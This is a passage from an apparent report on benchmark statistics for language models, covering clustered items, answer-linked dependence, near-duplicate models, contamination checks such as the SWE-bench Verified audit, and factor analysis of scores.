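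MMLU has 14,042 items in 57 subjects, or about 246 per subject. If *c* is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 245 × 0.02 = 5.9, so the test has the information of roughly 2,400 independent items. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.7 points to 1.7. The value of 0.02 is only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Assumed *c* | Design effect | Equivalent independent items |
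|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14,042 |
| 0.005 | 2.2 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 5.9 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 550 |
| 1 | 246 | 57 |

These figures also treat the subjects as equal in size. In reality they vary widely, which makes the loss larger for the same *c*.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* puts the effective sample size "closer to 57 than to 14,042". The paper estimates how features of a question's text relate to its difficulty, and allowing for clustering by subject increased the standard errors of those estimates by a median factor of 1.65. It also cast doubt on an apparent finding that text features predict difficulty better in science and maths than elsewhere. Shuffling individual items almost never produced so large a gap, but shuffling whole subjects produced one 8% of the time.

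For reading tests and translated questions, we have direct measurements. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without clustering. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has grade-school maths problems translated into several languages. The last two columns below follow from the measured ratios, with *c* calculated as if all clusters in a test were the same size:

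| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.1 |

DROP is a less precise test than RACE-H even though it has nearly three times as many questions, because it provides only about a third of the information.

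Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. The 40 physics questions in the Intelligence Index, run five times each, give 200 answers. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which implies a *c* of one-third between answers to the same question. The 200 answers would then count as about 86 independent ones. Even unlimited repetition couldn't raise that number above 120, because the test would still contain only 40 questions.

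Part of *c* in these calculations comes from difficulty, since all the questions about an obscure passage may be hard. That part largely cancels when we compare two models on the same questions, which is one reason Miller recommends analysing the differences between their answers. The remaining correlation is closer to the kind that local independence rules out, such as when one model does better on passages about sport and the other on passages about history. We still need to account for clustering, but the design effect can be smaller.

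Whether to cluster also depends on the claim. If a buyer cares only about MMLU's 57 subjects, in MMLU's proportions, differences between subjects are part of what the buyer wants to measure. If the claim is about academic knowledge in general, the 57 subjects are a sample, and another set might have given a different score. People usually interpret composite scores in this second, more general way.

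### When questions share a correct answer

Dependence between questions with the same correct answer is easy to overlook because the questions can be about entirely different things. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found an example in BBH, which they report in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. They analysed 1,348 models' results on 5,761 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the model-sharing site Hugging Face publishes results for open-weight models.

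Their method, the latent space item response model (LSIRM), places models and items on a two-dimensional map:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>mi</sub>

Here θ<sub>m</sub> is the model's overall level, β<sub>i</sub> is how easy the item is, and d<sub>mi</sub> is the distance between the model and the item on the map. If θ and β sum to 2, a model at a distance of 0.5 has an 82% chance of answering correctly, and one at a distance of 3 has a 27% chance. Items end up close together when the same models do unexpectedly well on them.

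The researchers fitted the map without giving the program the correct answers. Even so, the 250 items in a task about following directions formed two separate groups, the 145 whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes". To measure this clustering across BBH, the researchers checked how often an item's ten nearest neighbours in the same task had the same correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.96 for Yes/No items, 0.89 for True/False and 0.37 for items answered with a letter.

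On Web of Lies, a set of 250 questions about who is telling the truth, a model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores, 49% and 51%, reflect little except how many answers of each kind the test contains. For these two models, the 250 questions provide hardly more information than one question of each kind would.

The scoring method contributes to the clustering. In a separate experiment with items from BBH and three other benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same but had the scoring program compare either the probabilities of labels such as "(B)" or those of the options' full text. Scoring by label increased the clustering by 0.06 among 17 models, and by 0.09 when they included an eighteenth. A simple preference for certain letters can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers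 reassigned the labels, models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in only 19%.

Next, they added a term to the formula for each combination of model and correct answer, so that a model could have, for example, a bonus on "Yes" items and a penalty on "No" items. They then ranked the models with and without these terms, holding all the other estimates fixed. A fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave nearly the same number of correct answers, 3,253 and 3,239. Leaving out the answer terms moved Phi from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

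This shows that a difference of 14 correct answers can hide very different results. On 2,158 items, one model was right and the other was wrong, and their order depends heavily on whether we count performance associated with particular answers. This does not prove that DeepSeek is really the 97th-best model. The terms describe a pattern without identifying its cause, which could be the answer's wording, label or position. They may also remove some real ability. For example, BBH's numerical answers all come from a task about counting objects, so a bonus on those answers could mean that a model counts well.

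How far models move in the ranking also depends on how the researchers define the terms. The median model moved 61 places when each answer had one term across all tasks, but only 22 when each task had its own. The second version, refitted from scratch, ranked Phi 615th and DeepSeek 229th, much closer together than before.

Another test counts against using the adjustment as a correction. If label scoring distorts the ranking and the adjustment repairs it, the adjusted ranking should be closer to the one from scoring the options' text. Instead, the adjustment lowered the rank correlation with the text-scored ranking from 0.98 to 0.88 among the 17 models. This isn't conclusive, because text scoring doesn't give the true ranking either. But the firm would do better to publish both rankings, or to score models the way its users will use them, than to publish the adjusted ranking alone.

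Dependence in BBH doesn't come only from the correct answers. In a separate analysis of 100 models, the map improved predictions of held-out answers even after the researchers accounted for each model's results on each combination of task and answer.

### Similar text and similar performance

The same problem arises between whole benchmarks. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* compares 89 benchmarks, most of them MMLU subjects or BBH tasks, using 32 models. The text similarity between two benchmarks was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not they belonged to the same category. Performance similarity was high for almost all pairs, and higher still for benchmarks from the same family, such as MMLU, or with the same question format.

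The paper interprets this as evidence that surface features such as format affect performance. But all six of its true-or-false tests come from BBH, while the multiple-choice tests it compares them with come from MMLU. Benchmark family and format therefore vary together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Its own measure, the "benchmark signature", uses perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the actual next word. The researchers took about 17 million short extracts from web pages, books, code and other ordinary text. For each benchmark, they searched for words whose perplexity across the 32 models best predicted the models' scores, and kept about 30. They call two benchmarks similar if the models have similar patterns of perplexity on the two sets of words.

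Sharing a family or format made no significant difference by this measure. Maths and logic had a similarity of 0.21, compared with an average of 0.105 between tests of different functions. Coding was the most isolated. The measure gives another way to look for related benchmarks without relying on similar wording or directly comparing scores.

Choosing about 30 words to fit 32 models risks overfitting, but the researchers checked for this. When they withheld two models completely, their predictions of those models' BBH scores were off by about 7 points on average. In a related test that left out one model at a time, guessing the average score was off by about 18 points. Repeating the BBH analysis on a different collection of text gave a similar pattern of relationships (correlation 0.895). So the signatures seem to contain real information. It's less clear that they have removed the bias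 from format, because a noisy measure would also show weak differences between families.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, looks for similarity between benchmarks in a model's internal activity. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A benchmark's footprint is the set of features its questions activate. MATH's footprint contains 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K's contains 10% of MATH's. MATH's footprint is therefore about six times as large, which may explain part of the asymmetry.

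The researchers then asked whether benchmarks with similar footprints also produce similar scores. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with performance similarity. But models that train for longer improve at nearly everything, which makes even unrelated benchmarks correlate. To remove this effect, the researchers used MMLU as a stand-in for general ability and calculated partial correlations:

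r<sub>AB·M</sub> = (r<sub>AB</sub> − r<sub>AM</sub>r<sub>BM</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>AM</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>BM</sub>²)]

where A and B are the two benchmarks and M is MMLU. If all three correlations are 0.9, for instance, the partial correlation between A and B is (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.47. About half of the apparent similarity disappears. With this correction, the correlation between feature overlap and performance similarity rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

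Both studies find that raw agreement between scores doesn't reliably show whether two benchmarks test the same thing. The perplexity study replaces the scores with another signal, while Qwen-Scope subtracts general ability from them. Qwen-Scope's correction relies on MMLU being a good measure of general ability, and it may also remove knowledge or skill at multiple-choice questions. The rise from 0.68 to 0.76 could easily be due to chance, because the 28 pairs come from only eight benchmarks, with each benchmark appearing in seven pairs, and the scores come from 26 checkpoints (saved versions of models) taken during pre-training.

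### Models that are near copies

Developers often build new models from old ones. They fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, merge several models by averaging their parameters, or upload an existing model under another name. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 1.86 million model entries on Hugging Face and 3 million recorded links between parents and descendants. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), one family on the leaderboard, built around Qwen2.5-7B, has 143 members.

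Thousands of leaderboard entries represent far fewer independent cases. According to Kearns, the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had 4,576 models when it closed to submissions in March 2025. The 1,000 leaderboard entries used in the MMLU audit included 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of model family and size.

Near copies of models make correlations between benchmarks look more certain than they are. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 across 1,000 independent models, the 95% interval is 0.78 to 0.82. With 50 independent models, it is 0.67 to 0.88.

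Fine-tuned versions of the same models can also produce a strong correlation from very little independent data. Suppose two original models each have 100 fine-tuned versions. One family averages 80 in maths and 70 in geography, and the other averages 50 and 40. Within each family, scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 5, and maths scores are unrelated to geography scores. Across all 200 versions, the two subjects have a correlation of 0.9. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two original models, one of which may just have had more training.

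Near copies of models don't distort every result. When the MMLU audit recalculated one set of correlations using only the 869 distinct checkpoints, they changed by no more than 0.002, though many of those checkpoints were still close relatives. Estimates of item difficulty also seem fairly robust. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* left out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, estimated the properties of items in a science test from the other models, and used those estimates to predict the Mixtral models' accuracy from a subset of their answers. The typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with just over 3 when the held-out models were chosen at random.

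### What to do about it

The firm should start by recording each question's passage, subject, template, answer format and grader, and each model's base model and size. Model names are not enough, because the same model can appear under different names. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) gives the example of "Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct" and "llama-3-70b-instruct". If developers don't declare which model theirs was built from, comparing the models' parameters may reveal it, as in *Who Built This Model?* (2026).

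The firm can then calculate clustered standard errors, as Miller does, or resample whole clusters. For DROP, resampling means drawing 588 passages at random from the original 588, allowing repeats, and keeping all the questions for each passage drawn. The firm calculates the score, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as its interval. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does this. Resampling individual questions would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

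Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate adjustment for each cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a model assumes dependence is about equally strong in every cluster. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, Miller's formula handles the difference better.

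All these methods need enough clusters. *GYROval* gives a standard minimum of about 50 and notes that with only 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. But no formula can make up for having only three or four model families.

The simplest remedy when calculating correlations between benchmarks is to keep one model per family. The choice of model could affect the result, so the firm should draw one at random from each family, calculate the correlations, and repeat this many times. If maths and coding scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all the models but only 0.5 with one model per family, most of the original correlation came from counting related models as separate cases.

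## Checking for contamination and training aimed at the test

Keeping one model per family won't protect the imaginary firm if several families were trained on the same leaked questions. Before interpreting a high score, the firm needs to know whether the models solved the questions or reproduced memorized answers.

### Which kinds of exposure matter

| Exposure | Example | Effect on the link between score and ability |
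|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The training data contains a maths question and its answer | Breaks it wherever the model remembers the answer |
| Paraphrase or translation | The training data contains a reworded or Arabic version | Breaks it if the answer carries over |
| Derived data | Another model turned benchmark questions into practice problems | Breaks it if the new problems are close enough to give away the answers |
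| Live lookup | An agent finds the solution on the web during the test | Breaks it, even if the training data was clean |
| Practice on the format | The model learns to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter | Can leave it intact, but makes comparisons with unpractised models unfair |

On a knowledge test, leakage can look like ordinary learning, because a model that memorised a question about the capital of Peru does know the capital of Peru. But the few hundred questions on a geography test are meant to represent thousands of others, and a model that memorised the test may not know the answers to any of those.

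Separate precautions are needed when models could look up answers during a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that when the model attempted Humanity's Last Exam with web access, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another Claude model review the transcripts, and marked answers wrong if they came from a source about the exam. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in public software, has a similar problem because a project's later history contains the human fix. Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access before each test, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

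### How memorised answers change a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the items and gets a share *p* of the others right. If the memorised items are typical of the test, then

observed score = m + (1 − m)p

If a model with a true accuracy of 60% has memorised 20% of the questions, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. This raises its log-odds from 0.41 to 0.75, an increase of about 0.35. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 on the ECI scale, so the same increase on WeirdML would correspond to a capability about 4 points higher, though uncontaminated results on other benchmarks would reduce the effect.

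The score also depends on which items the model memorised. It stays at 60% if the model would have got them all right anyway, and rises to 80% if it would have got them all wrong.

When every model has memorised the same share of the test questions, the ranking can stay the same while the gaps between scores shrink. If that share is 20%, true accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% become scores of 60%, 68% and 76%, which reduces the gaps from 10 points to 8. Unequal contamination is worse because it can change the ranking. A clean model with a true accuracy of 65% would rank below a contaminated one that scores 68% but has a true accuracy of 60%.

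Fitting an IRT model gives some protection against contamination. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that exposure lowers an item's discrimination, which makes sense if weak and strong models alike have memorised the answer. The fit would then give the item less weight. But newer models tend to be stronger and more exposed to old benchmarks. If only the newer models have memorised an item, it will separate them from older models better than it should, and the fit may give it more weight.

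### A leak that looks like a general ability

A leak that covers several benchmarks can make unrelated abilities appear to have a common cause. In a hypothetical set of ten benchmarks that test unrelated abilities, half of the models haven't seen the leaked data and average 60% on each benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The other half trained on the leaked data and memorised 20% of every benchmark, so they average 68%, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

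The 8-point gap between the groups adds 16 to the variance of every benchmark, and the average variance within the groups is 20.5, so any two benchmarks correlate at 16 / (16 + 20.5), or 0.44. The first principal component explains 49% of the variance, compared with 10% without the leak. This component mostly reflects which models trained on the leaked collection, but an analyst might mistake it for general ability.

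Real contamination can also affect several benchmarks and differ between models. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles the results of earlier contamination checks on ten open-weight models and seven multilingual benchmarks. Two versions of Mistral 7B v0.3 and two of Gemma 2 9B were contaminated on all seven. Researchers had checked an older Gemma model on five of the benchmarks and found contamination on two. These results don't show how much contamination raised scores or how much of the correlation between benchmarks it explains.

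The firm can check for this problem by adding a private benchmark that no model could have trained on. If the common factor is a real ability, the private benchmark should correlate with it about as strongly as comparable public ones do. A much weaker correlation suggests a leak, but it could also mean that the private benchmark tests something different.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for benchmark text. Developers can do this for their own models, but outsiders usually can't see the data and have to search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% met this criterion. A question can be on the web without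 being in a model's training data, and a search engine can miss pages that a developer used.

A developer who finds leaked items can remove them and recalculate the score. *IronLLM* (2026) describes this check for a family of small models, using both matching text and embeddings. On most benchmarks, the scores on the original and cleaned versions were within 2.5 points of each other. Such a small difference is reassuring only if the search found most of the leaked items. In the example with 20 memorised items out of 100, suppose the search finds 10. The score on the remaining items is 58 out of 90, or 64.4%. This is 3.6 points below the original score, but memorisation had inflated that score by 8 points.

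Tracing the sources of a training dataset can reveal leaked benchmark questions that no longer look like the originals. *Tracing the Roots* used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular training datasets, identify the datasets they came from, and trace those datasets too, which produced a map of 430 datasets and 971 links. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contains 38% of the questions in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level maths benchmark. Its makers never included the benchmark directly, but they used two other datasets that contained 79% and 58% of the benchmark's questions.

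A model trained on Caco-1.3M wouldn't necessarily memorise 38% of Omni-MATH, because a question that appears once among 1.3 million examples may have little effect on the model. Tracing lineage also misses any source that a dataset's makers don't name, as does the provenance check for shared questions.

### Rewriting the questions

Researchers can also give models new or altered questions of the same difficulty. A model that relied on memory should score lower on them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which some model families' accuracy was up to 13% lower on newly written counterparts of GSM8K's questions.

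A search showed that the training data of Claude Mythos Preview contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic altered 100 items by hand so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed roughly the same. For example, a question about the highest line on a chart might become one about the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals.

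Anthropic concluded that memorisation probably contributed little to the CharXiv score. The evidence supports this but isn't conclusive. The changes could have hidden a small effect of memorisation if they made the questions slightly easier, and 100 items are too few to rule out a difference of several points. But the result shows that finding a benchmark in the training data doesn't establish that its scores are inflated. Anthropic left the score for MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with images, out of the report because too few of its questions have natural variants to run the same check.

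Automatic rewriting is cheaper, but its results are harder to interpret. Reddy M and Karmakar had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase about 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 69.8%, but GPT-4o's rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. GPT-4o may have rewritten the questions in wording it handles better, or changed what some of them meant. People should check that each rewritten question still has the same answer and is about as hard.

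### Comparing release dates

A model can't have trained on questions published after its training cut-off. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after the cut-off for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's score of 97.6% can't come from having seen the solutions. The exam's six problems could still resemble older ones, and they are too few to cover much of mathematics.

The firm can also compare models from before and after a benchmark's publication. If newer models do better on it than their other scores predict, they may have trained on it, though there may be another reason, such as more training on the subject. The comparison also requires results from older models, and many famous benchmarks have hardly any. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) points out that a benchmark that was clean at publication may be partly contaminated a few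 months later, so the comparison has to account for each model's training cut-off.

### Testing for memory

Behavioural tests check a model's answers for signs of memorisation, so they can be used on closed models. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option from each of their 513 MMLU questions and asked the models to reconstruct it. In a second test, they hid a word from the question. On average, a model showed signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions, five times the share that the web search flagged.

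The higher figure is probably too high, because the researchers compared success at filling in the missing word with the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002%. Language models learn to predict words from context, and the other options give clues to a missing one, so a model can beat that baseline without having seen the question. A better baseline would be how often the same models can fill gaps in similar questions written after their training. The web search and the behavioural test also measure different things, so the true rate of contamination needn't lie between their results.

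The same paper estimates that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU scores. This estimate is the reported accuracy multiplied by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, not a measured difference between clean and contaminated questions.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tested whether models remembered benchmark questions by degrading the questions. In one condition, one copy of a model passed each of 100 questions as fully as possible to a second copy, which answered from that version. In the other, one or more copies deleted information, reworded the question and added irrelevant details before passing it on. Several models did better with the degraded versions. The researchers interpret this as scattered clues reviving memories of the benchmark.

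A simpler explanation for at least some of these gains is that the damaged condition could use several copies to rewrite a question, while the control used only one. Several rewritings may give the answering model more useful information, or more of the other copies' reasoning, than one faithful version. A fairer control would give the answering model the same number of faithful versions.

Anthropic's check on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, is easier to interpret. Without web access or extended reasoning, Claude Mythos Preview answered 24.0% correctly. Some of those answers came after long deductions, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the score counting only short responses, a better upper limit on memorisation. The model's normal score was 86.9%. The earlier formula then gives *p* = (0.869 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151), or 84.6%, so memory would have added about 2.3 points.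 That is small compared with the total score, but large compared with the model's 3.2-point lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI published it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons for stopping.

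OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description didn't specify.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention but the model recalled from the software's release notes.

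These faults give a model that has memorized the original fixes a large advantage when a test requires a detail that nobody could infer from the description. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least about 51 of the flawed problems. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or the flaws may be less serious than the auditors thought. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty, or 25 to 50 problems.

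Anthropic tested the first possibility by having a Claude model estimate how likely it was that each fix was memorised. Filtering out the likely cases at a fairly strict setting removed 8–15% of the problems from each of three SWE-bench editions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on the Verified edition was 13.1 points, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of it. But Anthropic acknowledges that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. The filter could also miss cases where a model has memorised how to fix a bug but writes the code differently.

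OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points exposure had added. Changes in test conditions can also raise scores, as they did when Epoch AI upgraded its set-up for the benchmark in February 2026. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer edition, SWE-bench Pro, where it still found signs of contamination, but fewer and milder ones.

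### Why a stable ranking doesn't protect a trend

Analysts often defend a composite by removing suspicious benchmarks and showing that the ranking hardly changes. This can support the ranking but not the trend, which depends on the distances between models. Suppose the leading models of three successive years have true accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60%. If only the newest has memorised 20% of the test, the scores are 40%, 50% and 68%. The ranking is unchanged, but the last year's gain appears to be 18 points instead of 10, so steady progress looks like acceleration.

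Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found how much this can matter when economists use benchmark scores to measure prices. Following the posted price of each model over its life gives an annual fall of 0.07 on a log scale, or about 7%. That misses most of the improvement for buyers, because better models keep arriving at similar prices. Zhu therefore estimated the price of constant quality:

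log price = α + βθ + δ<sub>t</sub> + error

Here α is a constant, θ is a model's ability, β is the increase in log price per unit of ability, and δ<sub>t</sub> is the price level in month *t* for a model of fixed ability. The ability estimates come from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, ten of which link the older and newer models.

Zhu then checked whether any linking benchmark favoured models from certain years more than their ability would predict. Zhu had planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark, but couldn't for seven of the ten because nearly every model was newer than the benchmark. Comparing models by calendar year was possible for nine benchmarks and flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could differences in how developers trained models in different years.

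Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 across 496 models. But in the paper's first version, it slowed the estimated annual price fall by 0.49 log points, from a starting figure of 0.73. A later version dropped the final month, when a change of data source had distorted prices, and reported results for several ways of handling uncertainty in the ability estimates:

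| Treatment of ability estimates | Annual fall, all ten linking benchmarks | Annual fall, six removed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned in advance, with uncertainty included | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

A third treatment, which corrects each estimate for its expected error, gave a difference of 0.40 (interval 0.23 to 0.59). In ordinary percentages, the planned analysis shows prices falling by 40% a year with all ten benchmarks and by 29% a year without the six. The interval from the planned analysis includes zero, so the original figure of 0.49 overstates the evidence.

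Removing the benchmarks changed how far apart the models were in estimated ability, and therefore the relationship between ability and price. With the ability estimates treated as exact, the median β fell from 1.00 to 0.48 per standard deviation of ability. If the average model improves by one standard deviation while posted prices stay the same, the first value implies that the price of constant quality fell by 1.00 log points, and the second that it fell by 0.48. A rank correlation can't show this change because it depends only on the models' order.

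The change doesn't prove contamination distorted the original trend, because removing any six of the ten linking benchmarks might change the spacing a lot, even if all of them were clean. Zhu could test this by removing other sets of six and seeing how often the trend changes as much. Anyone who uses ECI to claim that progress has accelerated should do a similar check and report how much the trend changes as well as the ranking.

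### Practising for the test

Developers can raise a model's score without training it on the test's questions. They might train it on thousands of other school maths problems, or teach it to choose between four lettered options. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt distinguished this practice from leakage and argued that it isn't cheating. But it can make one model family look better than another simply because its developers trained it more on tasks like those in the test.

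To correct for this, they fine-tuned every model on the same relevant data before testing. As models got more of this fine-tuning, some apparently sudden jumps in ability with model size gradually disappeared. The method shows which model would do best after equal preparation, but a buyer who plans to use the models as they are may care more about their scores without fine-tuning. The method also requires permission to fine-tune the models, which developers of closed models may not give.

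Practice can make a test score more or less accurate, depending on what the model learns. If the model could already solve the problems but gave its answers in the wrong form, its score will reflect its ability better once it learns the right one. But if it learns a trick that works only on this type of question, its score will overstate its ability elsewhere. Song and colleagues argue that benchmark scores mix the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks with "exam-oriented competence", the skill of producing correct answers under a test's particular rules. A tester could separate the two by giving the model the same problems in several formats, along with new kinds of problem that need the same skills.

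### Private, refreshed and encoded tests

Keeping questions private prevents developers from collecting them from the web. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes a leaderboard and some examples but keeps the real questions secret. Outsiders can't check the answer key, look for shared items or repeat the test, so they have to trust its owner. Privacy also doesn't fully prevent leaks, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. OpenAI favours privately written tasks graded by experts, but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources.

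Refreshed tests replace old questions with new ones. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) instead measures how well models predict newly published text. It focuses on base models, which haven't yet had the training that makes them assistants. New material reduces the risk of contamination, but comparing scores over time requires linking each edition to the last through models or questions used in both, which adds to the cost. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models is growing 3- to 18-fold a year. One run of nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $40,000.

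Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A language model converts text into internal numbers before it produces an answer. The benchmark's makers would run each question through a reference model and replace the question's text with the numbers the model needs to produce an answer. They would publish these numbers with the answer in plain text. Training normally requires the original words, so developers couldn't simply add the published files to their training data. To test a different model, an evaluator would translate the numbers into that model's internal format.

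A serious weakness is that a model could score badly only because the numbers were translated poorly. The evaluator would also need access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models unless their developers do the testing. The encoding may also fail to hide the text. In many current models, some of the numbers stored at the first layer depend only on the word or word fragment at that position. Anyone with the reference model could calculate those numbers for its whole vocabulary and use them to look up the original question.

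For now, the firm would probably do best to keep a fixed set of private questions and replace the rest every year. It could publish each retired set so that outsiders can check the questions and answers. If a new model gains much more on the fixed set than on the fresh questions, the fixed set may have leaked, and the firm should stop using it to measure progress.

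## Testing how many abilities the scores reflect

After removing shared and leaked questions, the imaginary firm needs at least four benchmarks to test its claim that one ability explains most of the agreement between its maths, coding and science scores. Its three benchmarks have three correlations, and a statistical model with one ability has three loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on that ability. Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so the model would almost always fit, even if the claim were false. Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model could fail to fit.

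### What each method does

Suppose the firm runs thousands of language models on two maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Web coding | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Web coding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Debugging | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

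All four scores rise and fall together, and the correlation is stronger between benchmarks in the same subject. The matrix only describes this pattern, so the firm needs other methods to find out what could produce it.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most across models. The first component weights all four benchmarks equally and accounts for 75% of the total variance. The second accounts for 15% and is high for models that are better at maths than at coding. The other two account for 5% each. Under the Kaiser criterion, an analyst keeps a component only if its variance, called its eigenvalue, is greater than 1, the variance of a single standardised benchmark. The eigenvalues are 3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the analyst would keep one component. The analyst would also keep one under parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with those from random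 tables of the same size.

Exploratory factor analysis separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each, including noise, and it allows any benchmark to load on any factor. With one factor, the best fit gives every benchmark a loading of about 0.82, which implies a correlation of 0.67 (0.82 × 0.82) for every pair. That is too low for pairs in the same subject and too high for the others. A model with two factors can match all six correlations.

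In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which benchmarks depend on which factors, then checks whether the observed correlations match those expected under the theory. For example, the firm could propose a maths ability and a coding ability that correlate at 0.75. If every loading is about 0.89, two benchmarks in the same subject should correlate at 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8, and two in different subjects at 0.89 × 0.75 × 0.89, or about 0.6. These values match the observed correlations, so the theory fits perfectly.

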